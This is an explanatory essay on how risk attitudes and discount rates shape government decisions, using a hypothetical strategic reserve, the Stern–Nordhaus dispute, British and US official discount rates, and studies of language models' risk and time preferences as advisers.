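The simplest way is to take the average, which economists call the expected value. If outcome *x*₁ has probability *p*₁, outcome *x*₂ has probability *p*₂, and so on, then:

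Expected value = *p*₁ × *x*₁ + *p*₂ × *x*₂ + …

Under this rule, a catastrophe ten times as large as another but a tenth as likely is no worse. The reserve narrowly passed at a discount rate of 3.5 percent. If the government uses 5 percent instead, the protection is worth 20 / 1.05^20 = 7.5 billion today, and a risk-neutral adviser rejects the reserve.

Most people care about more than the average outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss where you win 10 or lose 1 with one where you win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone would treat them as equal.

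One explanation is that an extra billion matters less to people who already have many. Economists call the benefit of an outcome its utility, written *u*(*x*), and average the utilities instead of the amounts:

Expected utility = *p*₁ × *u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂ × *u*(*x*₂) + …

A common choice for *u* is the logarithm, which makes every doubling of wealth equally valuable. Suppose the country and its neighbors have 250 billion at stake in all, so that the crisis would leave them with 50 billion. The most that an adviser with logarithmic utility would pay at the time of the danger is the amount *X* that makes paying exactly as good as facing the danger:

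ln(250 − *X*) = 0.9 × ln 250 + 0.1 × ln 50

This gives 37.2 billion, which is worth 14.0 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate. The adviser therefore recommends the reserve, although the risk-neutral adviser rejected it using the same forecast and discount rate.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 250 billion is at stake. If 1,000 billion were at stake, the same adviser would pay only 22.1 billion, or 8.3 billion today, and would reject the reserve. It recommends the reserve only when less than about 410 billion is at stake. So the adviser has to decide whether "at stake" means the threatened industries, the government's budget or the wealth of the whole region, and a minister is unlikely to know that the adviser made this choice. Logarithmic utility also leads to extreme advice about ruin, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The adviser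 would give up almost all of the 250 billion to remove even a one in a billion chance of losing all of it.

Another rule, maximin, ignores probabilities altogether. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

Choose the option *a* with the highest value of min *u*(*a*, *s*), where *s* ranges over everything that might happen

An adviser following maximin would pay up to 200 billion at the time of the danger to prevent the crisis, whether its chance was 10 percent or one in a billion. The rule has some appeal when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the worst outcome would be unbearable. But its advice depends on which disasters the adviser thinks of. Suppose there is a minute chance that a rival state will mistake the stockpile for war preparations and attack, causing a loss of 300 billion. If an attack is possible only when the reserve exists, the worst outcome of building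 now is worse than the worst outcome of not building, so maximin rejects building.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule between these extremes, called risk-weighted expected utility. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best, starts from the worst, and adds each improvement multiplied by a weight. The weight is a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well:

Risk-weighted expected utility = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(chance of *x*₂ or better) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + …

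If *r* leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r* squares them, better outcomes count for less and the adviser is risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply the squared version to a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100. The average gain is 50, but the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the adviser would refuse the bet. If utility is measured in billions, going without the reserve is worth −200 + 0.81 × 200 = −38, so the adviser would pay up to 38 billion for the reserve at the time of the danger.

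Buchak's rule can explain choices that diminishing utility can't. In a problem from the French economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting $1 million has a utility of 1. Under expected utility, the first preference implies that $5 million has a utility below 1.1, while the second implies a utility above 1.1. If people square the probabilities, both preferences are consistent with any utility for $5 million between about 1.2 and 3. Defenders of expected utility can reply that this pair of preferences is a mistake.

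| Rule | Most it would pay at the time of the danger | In today's money, at 5 percent | Advice at a cost of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 20 billion | 7.5 billion | Do not build |
| Logarithmic utility, 250 billion at stake | 37.2 billion | 14.0 billion | Build |
| Risk-weighted, probabilities squared | 38 billion | 14.3 billion | Build |
| Maximin | 200 billion | 75.4 billion | Build |

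A minister who sees only the word "build" can't tell which rule produced it, or whether a risk attitude produced it at all. An adviser that squares a 90 percent chance of safety gives safety a weight of 81 percent and the crisis a weight of 19 percent. It is then willing to spend exactly as much as a risk-neutral adviser that put the chance of a crisis at 19 percent. Historians could dispute a 19 percent estimate, but they would have nothing to dispute if the adviser agreed that the chance was 10 percent and gave the crisis almost twice that weight.

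### Whether a state should be risk-neutral

A government has a reason to be less risk-averse than a household. A family may never recover from losing its home, but a government takes thousands of risks, and good and bad luck should roughly even out. In 1970, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind added that a government can spread a loss over so many taxpayers that each hardly notices it. They concluded that, under certain conditions, governments should judge public investments by expected value alone.

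Pooling risks can make attitudes to risk almost irrelevant. Suppose that instead of one crisis, the country faces 100 unrelated dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of costing 2 billion. The average loss is still 20 billion, but the chance of losing more than 40 billion is less than one in 1,000. The adviser with logarithmic utility would recommend paying up to about 20.1 billion to remove all these dangers, compared with 37.2 billion for the single crisis. That 20.1 billion is worth 7.6 billion today, so its recommendation would now match the risk-neutral adviser's.

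This works only if the adviser considers the dangers together. An adviser that squares probabilities would pay about 23 billion to remove all the dangers at once, but a total of 38 billion if it considered each one separately. Ministers usually ask about one danger at a time, so a language model that treats each question separately could recommend far more protection than it would if it considered all the dangers together.

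The argument for risk neutrality fails when the dangers are linked. A pandemic can close factories, fill hospitals and cut tax revenue in the same month, leaving the government without good results elsewhere to offset the losses. Relying on a single AI adviser can link dangers that were previously separate, because one error in the model may affect every department's decisions.

Spreading a loss among taxpayers also protects them less when the loss is large relative to their wealth. A loss of 200 billion shared by 50 million people is 4,000 each. People with 100,000 each could bear that, but people with 5,000 each would lose four-fifths of what they have. Some losses, such as deaths, can't be spread at all. And a state that collapses can't recover through better luck later. Risk neutrality is therefore a sensible default for road schemes and computer systems, but much harder to defend for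 war or a severe pandemic, where strategic advice matters most.

### Whether language models have stable risk attitudes

To measure a risk attitude, researchers have to separate it from beliefs about danger. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six language models and 100 people steer a drone through a grid with hidden wind, decide how urgently a patient needed care, and divide money among investments of low, medium and high volatility. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five grades, from most cautious to most aggressive. For each participant, they fitted a curve that predicted the decision from the rated danger, and used the curve's average height as the measure of risk attitude. A model that acted boldly even when it rated the danger as high would have a high curve.

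Five of the models ranked in the same order of risk tolerance in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which accepted the most risk with the drone but the least with patients and money. The models' risk tolerance also fell within a narrow part of the human range. Each model's sensitivity to added danger varied more from task to task than its overall risk tolerance did.

These results suggest that many models have a risk attitude that carries over between subjects, but the evidence is weaker than the perfect ranking implies. The ranking is perfect only when Grok 4 is left out. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement. Six models would also tend to cover a narrower range than 100 people, even if both groups varied equally. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after flying, so their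 own choices may have influenced the ratings.

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models adapt when the stakes rise. For each model, six copies played poker against each other in 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45 percent of hands, while the three most cautious models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, entered between 18 and 23 percent. The researchers then raised the main compulsory bet from 10 chips to 50, 100 and finally 200, while every player still started with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most. On the fitted trend, it entered nearly 5 percentage points fewer hands with each increase. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising the bet before the shared cards appeared. Gemini hardly changed, but it had less room to because it was already playing few hands.

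Poker is a less precise test of risk attitude, since a model may enter a hand because it overrates its cards. Larger compulsory bets also make waiting more expensive, so playing fewer hands isn't clearly the cautious response. The experiment better shows how much the results of a risk attitude depend on the other players. Every model won about 17 percent of hands against copies of itself, but when the six models played each other, GPT-5.4 won 31 percent and Gemini 8 percent. If a government's rivals also use AI advisers, the same degree of boldness could succeed against one rival and fail against another.

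### How post-training changes willingness to take risks

Post-training meant to make models harmless, helpful and honest also seems to make them more cautious about money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five tests of risk attitude, repeating each test 100 times. In one test, a model had $10 and could bet any part of it on a gamble with a 67 percent chance of losing the bet and a 33 percent chance of winning 2.5 times the bet. The gamble gains an average of 15.5 cents per dollar bet, so a risk-neutral player would bet everything. Some models consistently did, while others bet little or nothing.

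Models with better ratings for safe or ethical behavior tended to be more risk-averse. To find out whether training for such behavior was the cause, researchers further trained five models on up to 178 example conversations that contrasted good answers, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb, with bad ones. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. The added caution persisted even when the researchers told the models to be risk-loving.

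The training also affected what the models predicted. Ouyang and colleagues had them read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and forecast how much the companies would invest. Light or moderate training sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but heavy training made them too low. A government could not correct for this caution by using the model's forecasts and ignoring its recommendations, because the forecasts would already be biased.

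Instructions can still change a model's behavior substantially. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave several small models a 13-question test that financial planners use, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. A version of Alibaba's Qwen trained to follow instructions scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 when told to be aggressive and 15.9 when told to be cautious. The version without this training varied less, from 17.9 to 38.2. This is compatible with Ouyang and colleagues' finding, since a prompt can make a model bolder but still more cautious than it would be without the ethical training.

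Wang and colleagues also used a wide range of utility functions to try to predict the models' choices between gambles. The best function predicted 94 percent of choices for one model but only 60 percent for another, not much better than chance. So for some models, a single number for "risk attitude" may describe very little of how they choose.

The link between ethical training and caution is plausible, but its strength in the models governments use is uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues used models available in January 2025 and a small set of examples, while developers use far more material and several other kinds of training. A developer that rewarded decisiveness as well as harmlessness might get a different result.

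### Gains, losses and the language of statecraft

A model's choice can also depend on how a gamble is described. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option when the programs were described in terms of lives saved, but 78 percent chose the gamble when the same programs were described in terms of deaths. Their prospect theory explains this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and often take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

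*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested five language models for the same pattern. Each scenario offered a guaranteed half point, an even chance of one point, or a one in four chance of two points, so all three options averaged half a point. Half of the versions described the points as a gain and half as a loss to prevent. In the military scenarios, the options were to negotiate, match the other side's move, or escalate. The table combines the results for all five models.

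| Scenario | Took a risk when facing a loss | Took a risk when facing a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 92.0 percent | 11.2 percent |
| Border dispute | 74.8 percent | 32.5 percent |
| Border dispute, in French | 75.2 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Maritime crisis | 75.8 percent | 45.4 percent |
| Trade route dispute | 12.0 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Business merger | 34.4 percent | 37.6 percent |
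| Career change | 12.0 percent | 56.8 percent |

The sports scenario had the largest effect of all, which doesn't fit Payne's summary that military scenarios produced far larger effects than civilian ones. Among the other civilian scenarios, the career change had a large effect in the opposite direction. The sports result may partly reflect the facts of the scenario, since a coach whose team is 15 points behind with two minutes left has good reason to gamble. The models' team was in that position in the loss version, while the teams were tied in the gain version.

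Models seemed to avoid the riskiest option when the scenarios used the language of geopolitics. They picked it in 86 percent of the sports decisions that involved a loss. In the English-language geopolitical scenarios, they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions, although other simulated crises had raised fears of escalation. In French, they escalated in 6.4 percent of the decisions that involved a loss. Payne thinks that words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" lead models to act like responsible statesmen. Another explanation is that escalating has drawbacks that the points leave out. OpenAI's o3, for example, mentioned casualties, economic shock and doubtful allies when explaining a decision to match the rival's move. The options have equal average points, but they are no longer equivalent gambles for a model that considers such consequences.

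Payne also gave two of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form, and both were indifferent every time. He concludes that the bias comes from the language. But o3's calculations treat each point as equally valuable, apparently because it took this to be part of the problem. On that assumption, indifference is the correct answer, so this version may not have tested the models' own risk attitudes.

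A briefing could describe the reserve as protection for 200 billion or as a certain loss of 10 billion. Payne's results give some reason to expect the advice to differ between the two descriptions. We can't predict from those results which description would make advice to build more likely, because the direction of the effect changed with the subject.

### From laboratory gambles to advice

The experiments give governments a practical reason to be careful when they change models. Models differ in risk attitude, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that even an unannounced update could disrupt decisions tuned to the earlier version. A ministry could get different advice on the reserve even if the facts about it hadn't changed.

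Inferring a model's advice about the reserve from these experiments is much harder. Ouyang and colleagues raised the 10 dollars in their betting test to 1,000, which is still a trivial sum for a state. Behavior with small sums may reveal little about behavior with large ones. To avoid a 10 percent chance of losing 2 billion, the adviser with logarithmic utility would pay 0.201 billion, almost exactly the average loss, while the adviser that squares probabilities would pay 0.38 billion. Yet the two nearly agree about a loss of 200 billion, so testing them only on small losses would wrongly suggest that they would disagree about the crisis.

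Laboratory tests also make clear to the participant which option is safe. In the betting test, the cautious choice is to keep the money. In the reserve case, a model that tends to keep money might advise against building, while one that tends to avoid disasters would advise building. Both could get the same laboratory score for risk aversion, so it is unclear whether ethical training makes a model more or less likely to recommend the reserve.

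Real questions rarely come with probabilities attached, either. An adviser that can only put the chance of the crisis between 5 and 15 percent may plan for 15 percent out of ambiguity aversion, the economists' term for a dislike of unknown odds. A test with stated odds would not detect this. Finally, most of the experiments had models choose for themselves or play a role. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, hypothetical choices are a poor guide to real ones even among people. Payne's scenarios come closest to strategic advice, but they offer three ready-made options and a score in points, whereas a real adviser would help decide what the options are.

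### An adviser that copies its user or one with a fixed attitude

If an AI adviser will have a risk attitude, someone has to choose it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two approaches, mainly for AI systems that act on a person's behalf. A proxy agent copies its user's risk attitude, as a good personal assistant would. With off-the-shelf tools, developers set each tool's risk attitude within reasonable limits and disclose it, and users choose among the tools.

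Their menu follows the way investment firms present portfolios. In one firm's illustration, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way would have been 14 percent in the conservative portfolio and 44 percent in the aggressive one. Customers can see how much money caution would have cost them, and the firm doesn't need to know their exact attitude to risk.

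Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, think the off-the-shelf approach has considerable strengths. Methods of measuring people's risk attitudes often give inconsistent results, and a developer that copies a reckless user's attitude may share responsibility for any resulting harm. However, some people may care about the risks themselves as well as the results. An investor whose adviser secretly gambled her pension and won might still feel that the adviser had wronged her. Citizens could feel the same about a government that gambled with their safety and got lucky.

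If a state uses a proxy, it is hard to decide whose attitude to risk the system should copy. A minister may have more to fear from wasting 10 billion this year than from a crisis in 20 years, when someone else will be in office. A system that copied her choices would reproduce her worries about her career along with her views on public safety. Copying the public would require combining widely differing attitudes. In laboratory studies by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk-averse, 13 to 29 percent risk-neutral and 6 to 15 percent risk-seeking.

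Buchak proposes deciding for a group like this by adopting the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver with broken seat belts needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to arrive late because she was fixing the belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that her rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but overlooks the harm of depriving them of gains. The objection is strong for governments. If the 10 billion would otherwise have paid for hospitals, the reserve will leave some people worse off, and they too could complain that nobody asked their permission.

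A fixed and disclosed attitude to risk suits a state better, because a cabinet can know and debate it before asking for advice. Unlike investment firms, which can show decades of returns, no developer will have a long record of national catastrophes that its adviser did or didn't prevent. The developer could instead publish the adviser's answers to standard cases, such as the most it would pay to remove a 10 percent chance of losing 200 billion. With a choice of advisers, a minister who already wants the reserve could also try several and present the one that recommends it. To prevent this, the cabinet would have to choose the attitude before seeing the recommendation.

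A fixed risk attitude can still be more cautious about some decisions than others. Clatterbuck and colleagues include the option of a system whose risk attitude varies with the stakes and the subject according to set rules. Given the limits of pooling, a state has good reason to want an adviser that is nearly neutral about small, unrelated risks and averse to large losses that would strike everything at once. Logarithmic utility has this property without any special rule, but someone must first decide how much is at stake.

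## How much the future counts

A cabinet that has settled on an attitude to risk still has to compare 10 billion spent now with losses prevented in 20 years. With the same assumptions about the crisis, the reserve narrowly passed when the adviser discounted those losses at 3.5 percent a year, but a risk-neutral adviser rejected it at 5 percent.

### What a discount rate does

Most people would rather have £100 today than a promise of £100 in 20 years, even if they trust the promise and expect no inflation. They could invest the money in the meantime. They will probably be richer in 20 years, and so need it less. Some are just impatient. The discount rate compresses such reasons into one number, *r*, which an analysis applies once for each of the *t* years of delay:

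Value today = later value / (1 + *r*)^*t*

The reduction compounds. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, a benefit loses about 3 percent of its weight in one year, half in 20 years and 97 percent in a century.

The reserve costs 10 billion and prevents an average loss of 20 billion in 20 years' time. Preventing that loss is worth 15.1 billion today at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, 10.05 billion at 3.5 percent and 7.5 billion at 5 percent. Economists have defended rates across this range for public decisions. The recommendation changes at 3.53 percent, so an adviser that rounded its rate from 3.5 to 4 percent would reverse its advice.

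### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for choosing the rate goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

*g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *η* (eta) is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. *δ* (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less welfare counts just because it comes later.

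Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year and *η* is 1. People will be 2 percent richer next year, so an extra pound will do them about 2 percent less good than it would now. If *δ* is 0.5 percent, the analysis discounts that benefit by another 0.5 percent for being a year away. A pound next year therefore counts for about 2.5 percent less than a pound today (0.5 + 1 × 2).

Growth is a forecast. It may be hard to get right, but people in 20 years will be able to check it.

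Aversion to inequality, *η*, is mostly a moral choice. The logarithmic utility in the previous section is the case where *η* is 1, so doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra pound to them. If *η* is 2, doubling their income cuts that value to a quarter. Economists try to estimate *η* from how people save and insure themselves, or from how steeply governments tax the rich. These estimates describe how people handle their own money or which taxes a parliament chose, so they can't settle how much a gain to a poorer generation should count relative to a gain to a richer one.

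A high *η*, meaning strong aversion to inequality, raises the discount rate when the economy is growing. Future people will then be richer than we are, so the case for making sacrifices for them is weaker. If the economy shrinks, *g* is negative and the same aversion justifies larger sacrifices.

Pure time preference is the most disputed term. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. Many philosophers agree, because a person's date of birth seems no better a reason to ignore their suffering than their place of birth. On the other side, people generally care more about their children than about distant descendants, and an elected government answers to people who are alive now. No observation could show which side is right, and the choice depends partly on what standing people not yet born should have.

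### Stern and Nordhaus on climate policy

The best-known dispute over these parameters began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government. He concluded that unchecked warming would do damage equivalent to losing at least 5 percent of world output every year, and that preventing the worst of it would cost about 1 percent. He called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, also wanted to cut emissions, but recommended starting with modest cuts and making larger ones later.

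| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, *δ* | 0.1 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Aversion to inequality, *η* | 1 | 2 |
| Growth, *g* | 1.3 percent | about 2 percent |
| Discount rate, *r* | 1.4 percent | about 5.5 percent |
| Damage of 1,000 billion in 100 years, in today's money | 249 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Policy | Deep cuts at once, at about 1 percent of world output a year | Cuts of about 14 percent in 2015, rising to 43 percent in 2100 |

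The same damage in a century counts for about 50 times as much on Stern's parameters as on Nordhaus's. To see how much this mattered for policy, Nordhaus changed *δ* and *η* in his own model of the climate and the economy and kept the climate science the same. With Stern's values, the recommended carbon tax for 2015 rose from about $35 a ton to about $360. When he kept Stern's *δ* but raised *η* to 3, which brought the discount rate back up to market levels, the tax fell almost to its original level.

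This is strong evidence that the parameters explained most of the disagreement about policy, though it doesn't show whose parameters were better. The discount rate also isn't the only value judgment in climate economics. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought Stern might be right for the wrong reason, because the small chance of a climate catastrophe could justify fast action even at a higher rate.

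*δ* accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, though people often describe the dispute as one about *δ*. The rest comes from *η* and *g*. If Nordhaus had accepted Stern's *δ* and nothing else, his rate would have been 4.1 percent and he would still have rejected the reserve. Stern's *δ* combines a moral judgment with a forecast. He thought that the welfare of future people should count in full, so he set pure time preference at zero. He used the 0.1 percent for the risk that there won't be any future people, which implies a chance of nearly 10 percent that humanity dies out within a century.

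A minister who sees only the final rate can't tell which judgments produced it. If *η* is 1 instead of 2, Nordhaus's parameters give 1.5 + 1 × 2, or 3.5 percent. Britain used the same rate for two decades, but with a *δ* of only 0.5 percent and another 1 point for the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks 1.5 percent is far too high for pure time preference might accept the first 3.5 percent without knowing that it includes that figure.

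### Arguing for a rate or taking it from markets

Stern followed what economists call the prescriptive approach, in which the analyst gives moral reasons for each parameter. Nordhaus followed the descriptive approach, choosing *δ* and *η* so that the resulting discount rate matched the returns people actually get on their investments.

The main argument for using market returns is that the money could be invested instead. At 5 percent for 20 years, the reserve's 10 billion would grow to 26.5 billion, which is more than the 20 billion the reserve would save on average. A government that builds the reserve could therefore leave its successors worse off. But this is true only if the government would otherwise invest the money and leave it invested. If it would cut taxes instead, and people would spend most of what they gained on holidays, the 26.5 billion would not be available when the crisis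 comes.

A government that wants to follow the market also has to choose which market rate to use. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a report that the British Treasury commissioned from two economists, puts the return above inflation on 20-year British government bonds at 2.2 percent in June 2026. Its market-based estimates for the average public project, which is riskier than a bond, come to 3.9 percent. The reserve is worth 12.9 billion at the first rate and 9.3 billion at the second. The right rate depends on how risky the reserve is, which can't be read from market prices.

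Market rates also move for reasons that have nothing to do with future generations. Freeman and Groom attribute the recent gap between bond returns and the official British rate partly to quantitative easing, in which the central bank buys bonds to support the economy. A government that copied bond returns would have given people in 2100 more weight because of decisions made in the 2010s about inflation and unemployment. People not yet born can't buy or sell bonds. And someone who saves for her own retirement isn't expressing a view about how much strangers should sacrifice for other people's grandchildren.

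The prescriptive approach also has problems. Nordhaus complained that Stern had reasoned like a planner for the whole world and ignored how people really behave. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta worked out what Stern's parameters would require in a simple economy where investments earn 4 percent. The best share of income to save in that model is (*r* − *δ*) / (*η* × *r*), which is (4 − 0.1) / 4, or 97.5 percent. Hardly anyone thinks that people today should live on a fortieth of their income for the benefit of their richer descendants. Dasgupta concluded that *η* should be higher, which would have brought Stern's discount rate closer to Nordhaus's. The model leaves out technical progress, which makes future people richer without any saving, so 97.5 percent overstates the problem. The calculation is still a useful test, because a parameter that sounds fair can have consequences that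 its defenders would reject.

Freeman and Groom combine the approaches. They calculate a rate of 1.875 percent from the Ramsey rule, compare it with bond returns, a survey and other countries' guidelines, and settle on 2 percent before any adjustment for risk. This keeps the Treasury from depending on one fragile estimate, but it also makes it harder to tell which moral view the final rate reflects.

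### Official rates in Britain and the United States

Many governments set the discount rate centrally, which stops each analyst from choosing one and keeps some control over the judgment. In Britain, HM Treasury sets it in *The Green Book* (2013), the manual officials use to assess public spending proposals. According to the Treasury, the rate followed private returns until 2003, when the manual switched to one based on social welfare. The new rate was 3.5 percent for a project's first 30 years and lower after that.

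The Treasury's discount rate stayed at 3.5 percent until 2026. The Treasury appointed Freeman and Groom to review it in December 2025, received their report in June and in September announced a cut to 3 percent. John Healey, the finance minister, confirmed the cut in the October budget, and the Treasury updated the manual on 28 October. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

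The table breaks down the old rate and the one that Freeman and Groom recommended.

| Part of the rate | Until October 2026 | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, *δ* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aversion to inequality times growth, *ηg* | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1.25 × 1.5 = 1.875 |
| Possible economic disasters | 0 | −0.5 |
| Adjustment after comparison with other evidence | 0 | +0.125 |
| Risk | 1 | 1 |
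| Total, in percent | 3.5 | 3 |

The Treasury presented the cut as a way to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing", as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. Future people now count for more in British appraisals mainly because economists expect them to be less rich than previously forecast, rather than because the Treasury decided to care more about them. Pure time preference didn't change, and the lower growth forecast alone explains the whole reduction. The old growth figure of 2 percent was the average from 1949 to 1999, and Freeman and Groom replaced it with 1.5 percent, in line with newer data and official forecasts. Putting 1.5 percent into the old formula gives 0.5 + 1.5 + 1, or 3 percent, and the other changes cancel out.

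At 3 percent, the reserve is worth 11.1 billion and passes comfortably. Freeman and Groom add 1 point for risk because most public projects are most useful when the economy is doing well, which is when people need the benefits least. They reject Arrow and Lind's argument that governments can ignore such risks. But a reserve pays off in a crisis, when people need the money most, so Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of only 1.5 percent for "social insurance" such as preparing for pandemics. At that rate, the reserve is worth 14.8 billion.

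An adviser could easily count this effect twice. In the previous section, the adviser with logarithmic utility was willing to pay 37.2 billion at the time of the danger because it had already given extra weight to money in a crisis. Discounting that sum at 1.5 percent would add the same weight again. Freeman and Groom note that analysts can adjust for risk in either the benefits or the discount rate. If the adviser has already adjusted the benefits, it should use the risk-free rate of 2 percent.

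For benefits more than 30 years away, the review recommends lower discount rates, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A pound received in 100 years is worth 37 pence today at 1 percent and less than 1 penny at 5 percent. The average is about 19 pence, which is what a single rate of 1.7 percent would give. Over 20 years, the same method gives a rate of 2.6 percent. Over long periods, the average depends almost entirely on the low rate, because the value at the high rate shrinks to almost nothing. Uncertainty alone can therefore lead to rates that fall with time, without any special concern for distant generations.

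Of Freeman and Groom's recommendations, the one that matters most for hidden value judgments is that the Treasury should state one rate for each level of risk and length of time, and stop testing other rates. The old manual had officials repeat the calculation for very long projects with a *δ* of zero. Under the proposal, they would instead show the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately. A single rate prevents departments from picking whichever one favors their project. But ministers would lose the easiest way to find out whether a recommendation depends on the rate, which a table of undiscounted benefits doesn't show.

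In Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget sets the discount rates that US agencies use to assess regulations. In 2003 it told agencies to use both 3 percent, based on the long-run return on government bonds, and 7 percent, based on the return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2 percent for effects within 30 years, mainly because bond returns had fallen. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one.

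| Official rate | Reserve's worth today | Advice at a cost of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2003 to October 2026: 3.5 percent | 10.05 billion | Build, narrowly |
| Britain, since October 2026: 3 percent | 11.1 billion | Build |
| United States, 2023 version: 2 percent | 13.5 billion | Build |
| United States, 2003 version: 3 percent | 11.1 billion | Build |
| United States, 2003 version: 7 percent | 5.2 billion | Do not build |

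Circular A-4 covers regulations rather than stockpiles, but the comparison shows an advantage of the older American method. An official who has to report results at both 3 and 7 percent will find that they conflict, and the minister will see that the decision depends on the choice of rate. The disadvantage is that both rates are old estimates, and going back to them in 2025 also meant relying again on bond returns from before 2003.

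An AI adviser might use any of these rates unless someone tells it which to apply. British documents used 3.5 percent for more than 20 years, so a language model trained mostly on text from before October 2026 could keep using it without mentioning that the government has changed the rate.

### How language models choose between sooner and later

When nobody specifies a discount rate, a model may have its own tendency to be patient or impatient. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested many leading models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Its patience test consists of separate questions that make a model trade sooner payoffs against later ones. The test produces three scores, which measure how patient the model is, how consistent its choices are, and whether it can do the same kind of task when given a single, clearly specified objective. Without the last score,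 a model that is bad at compound interest could be mistaken for an impatient one.

Most of the recent models did well on consistency and competence, and rewording the prompt in 36 ways had little effect on their measured patience. Recent models therefore seem to have fairly stable tendencies on such questions. The competence scores also suggest that a model can follow a clear objective, such as a discount rate from the Treasury, instead of its own tendency. A cabinet would still have to check that the model did so in a long briefing, where the rate might affect a dozen estimates.

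Earlier models behaved differently. In a 2024 study, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less patient than people, and more patient in German and Mandarin than in some other languages. If so, a government could have changed how much weight a model's advice gave the future by asking in another language.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked inside a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones, it discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. Psychologists usually describe such choices with a curve in which value falls quickly at first and more slowly later:

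Value today = later value / (1 + *k* × days of delay)

For people in the comparison, *k* was about 0.013, which means a 77-day delay halves the value of money. For the model, *k* was below 0.005, so halving the value takes a delay of more than 200 days. The model still discounts the future far faster than is standard in public policy, where a benefit discounted at 3.5 percent takes 20 years to lose half its value. Applied to the reserve, the human curve would make the 20 billion worth about 0.2 billion today and the model's would make it worth between 0.6 and 1.6 billion, so the reserve would be rejected by a wide margin under either curve.

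There is no good reason to expect a model to advise a cabinet that way. The questionnaire asks about small sums that the same person will receive within months, and someone who takes the money now may need it for rent. A decision about the reserve makes some people pay to protect others, many of whom aren't yet adults, which raises a question of fairness that doesn't come up when people choose between two payments to themselves. A language model has no rent to pay or old age to save for, so it is unclear what its choices measure apart from the patterns it learned from human text.

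The small model also handled deadlines badly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it 960 investment questions that offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. In some of them, the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The model still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of 29 other models, only leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. This is consistent with the stability that Fish and colleagues found, since they tested mainly leading models and changed the wording of the question, while a deadline changes the right answer.

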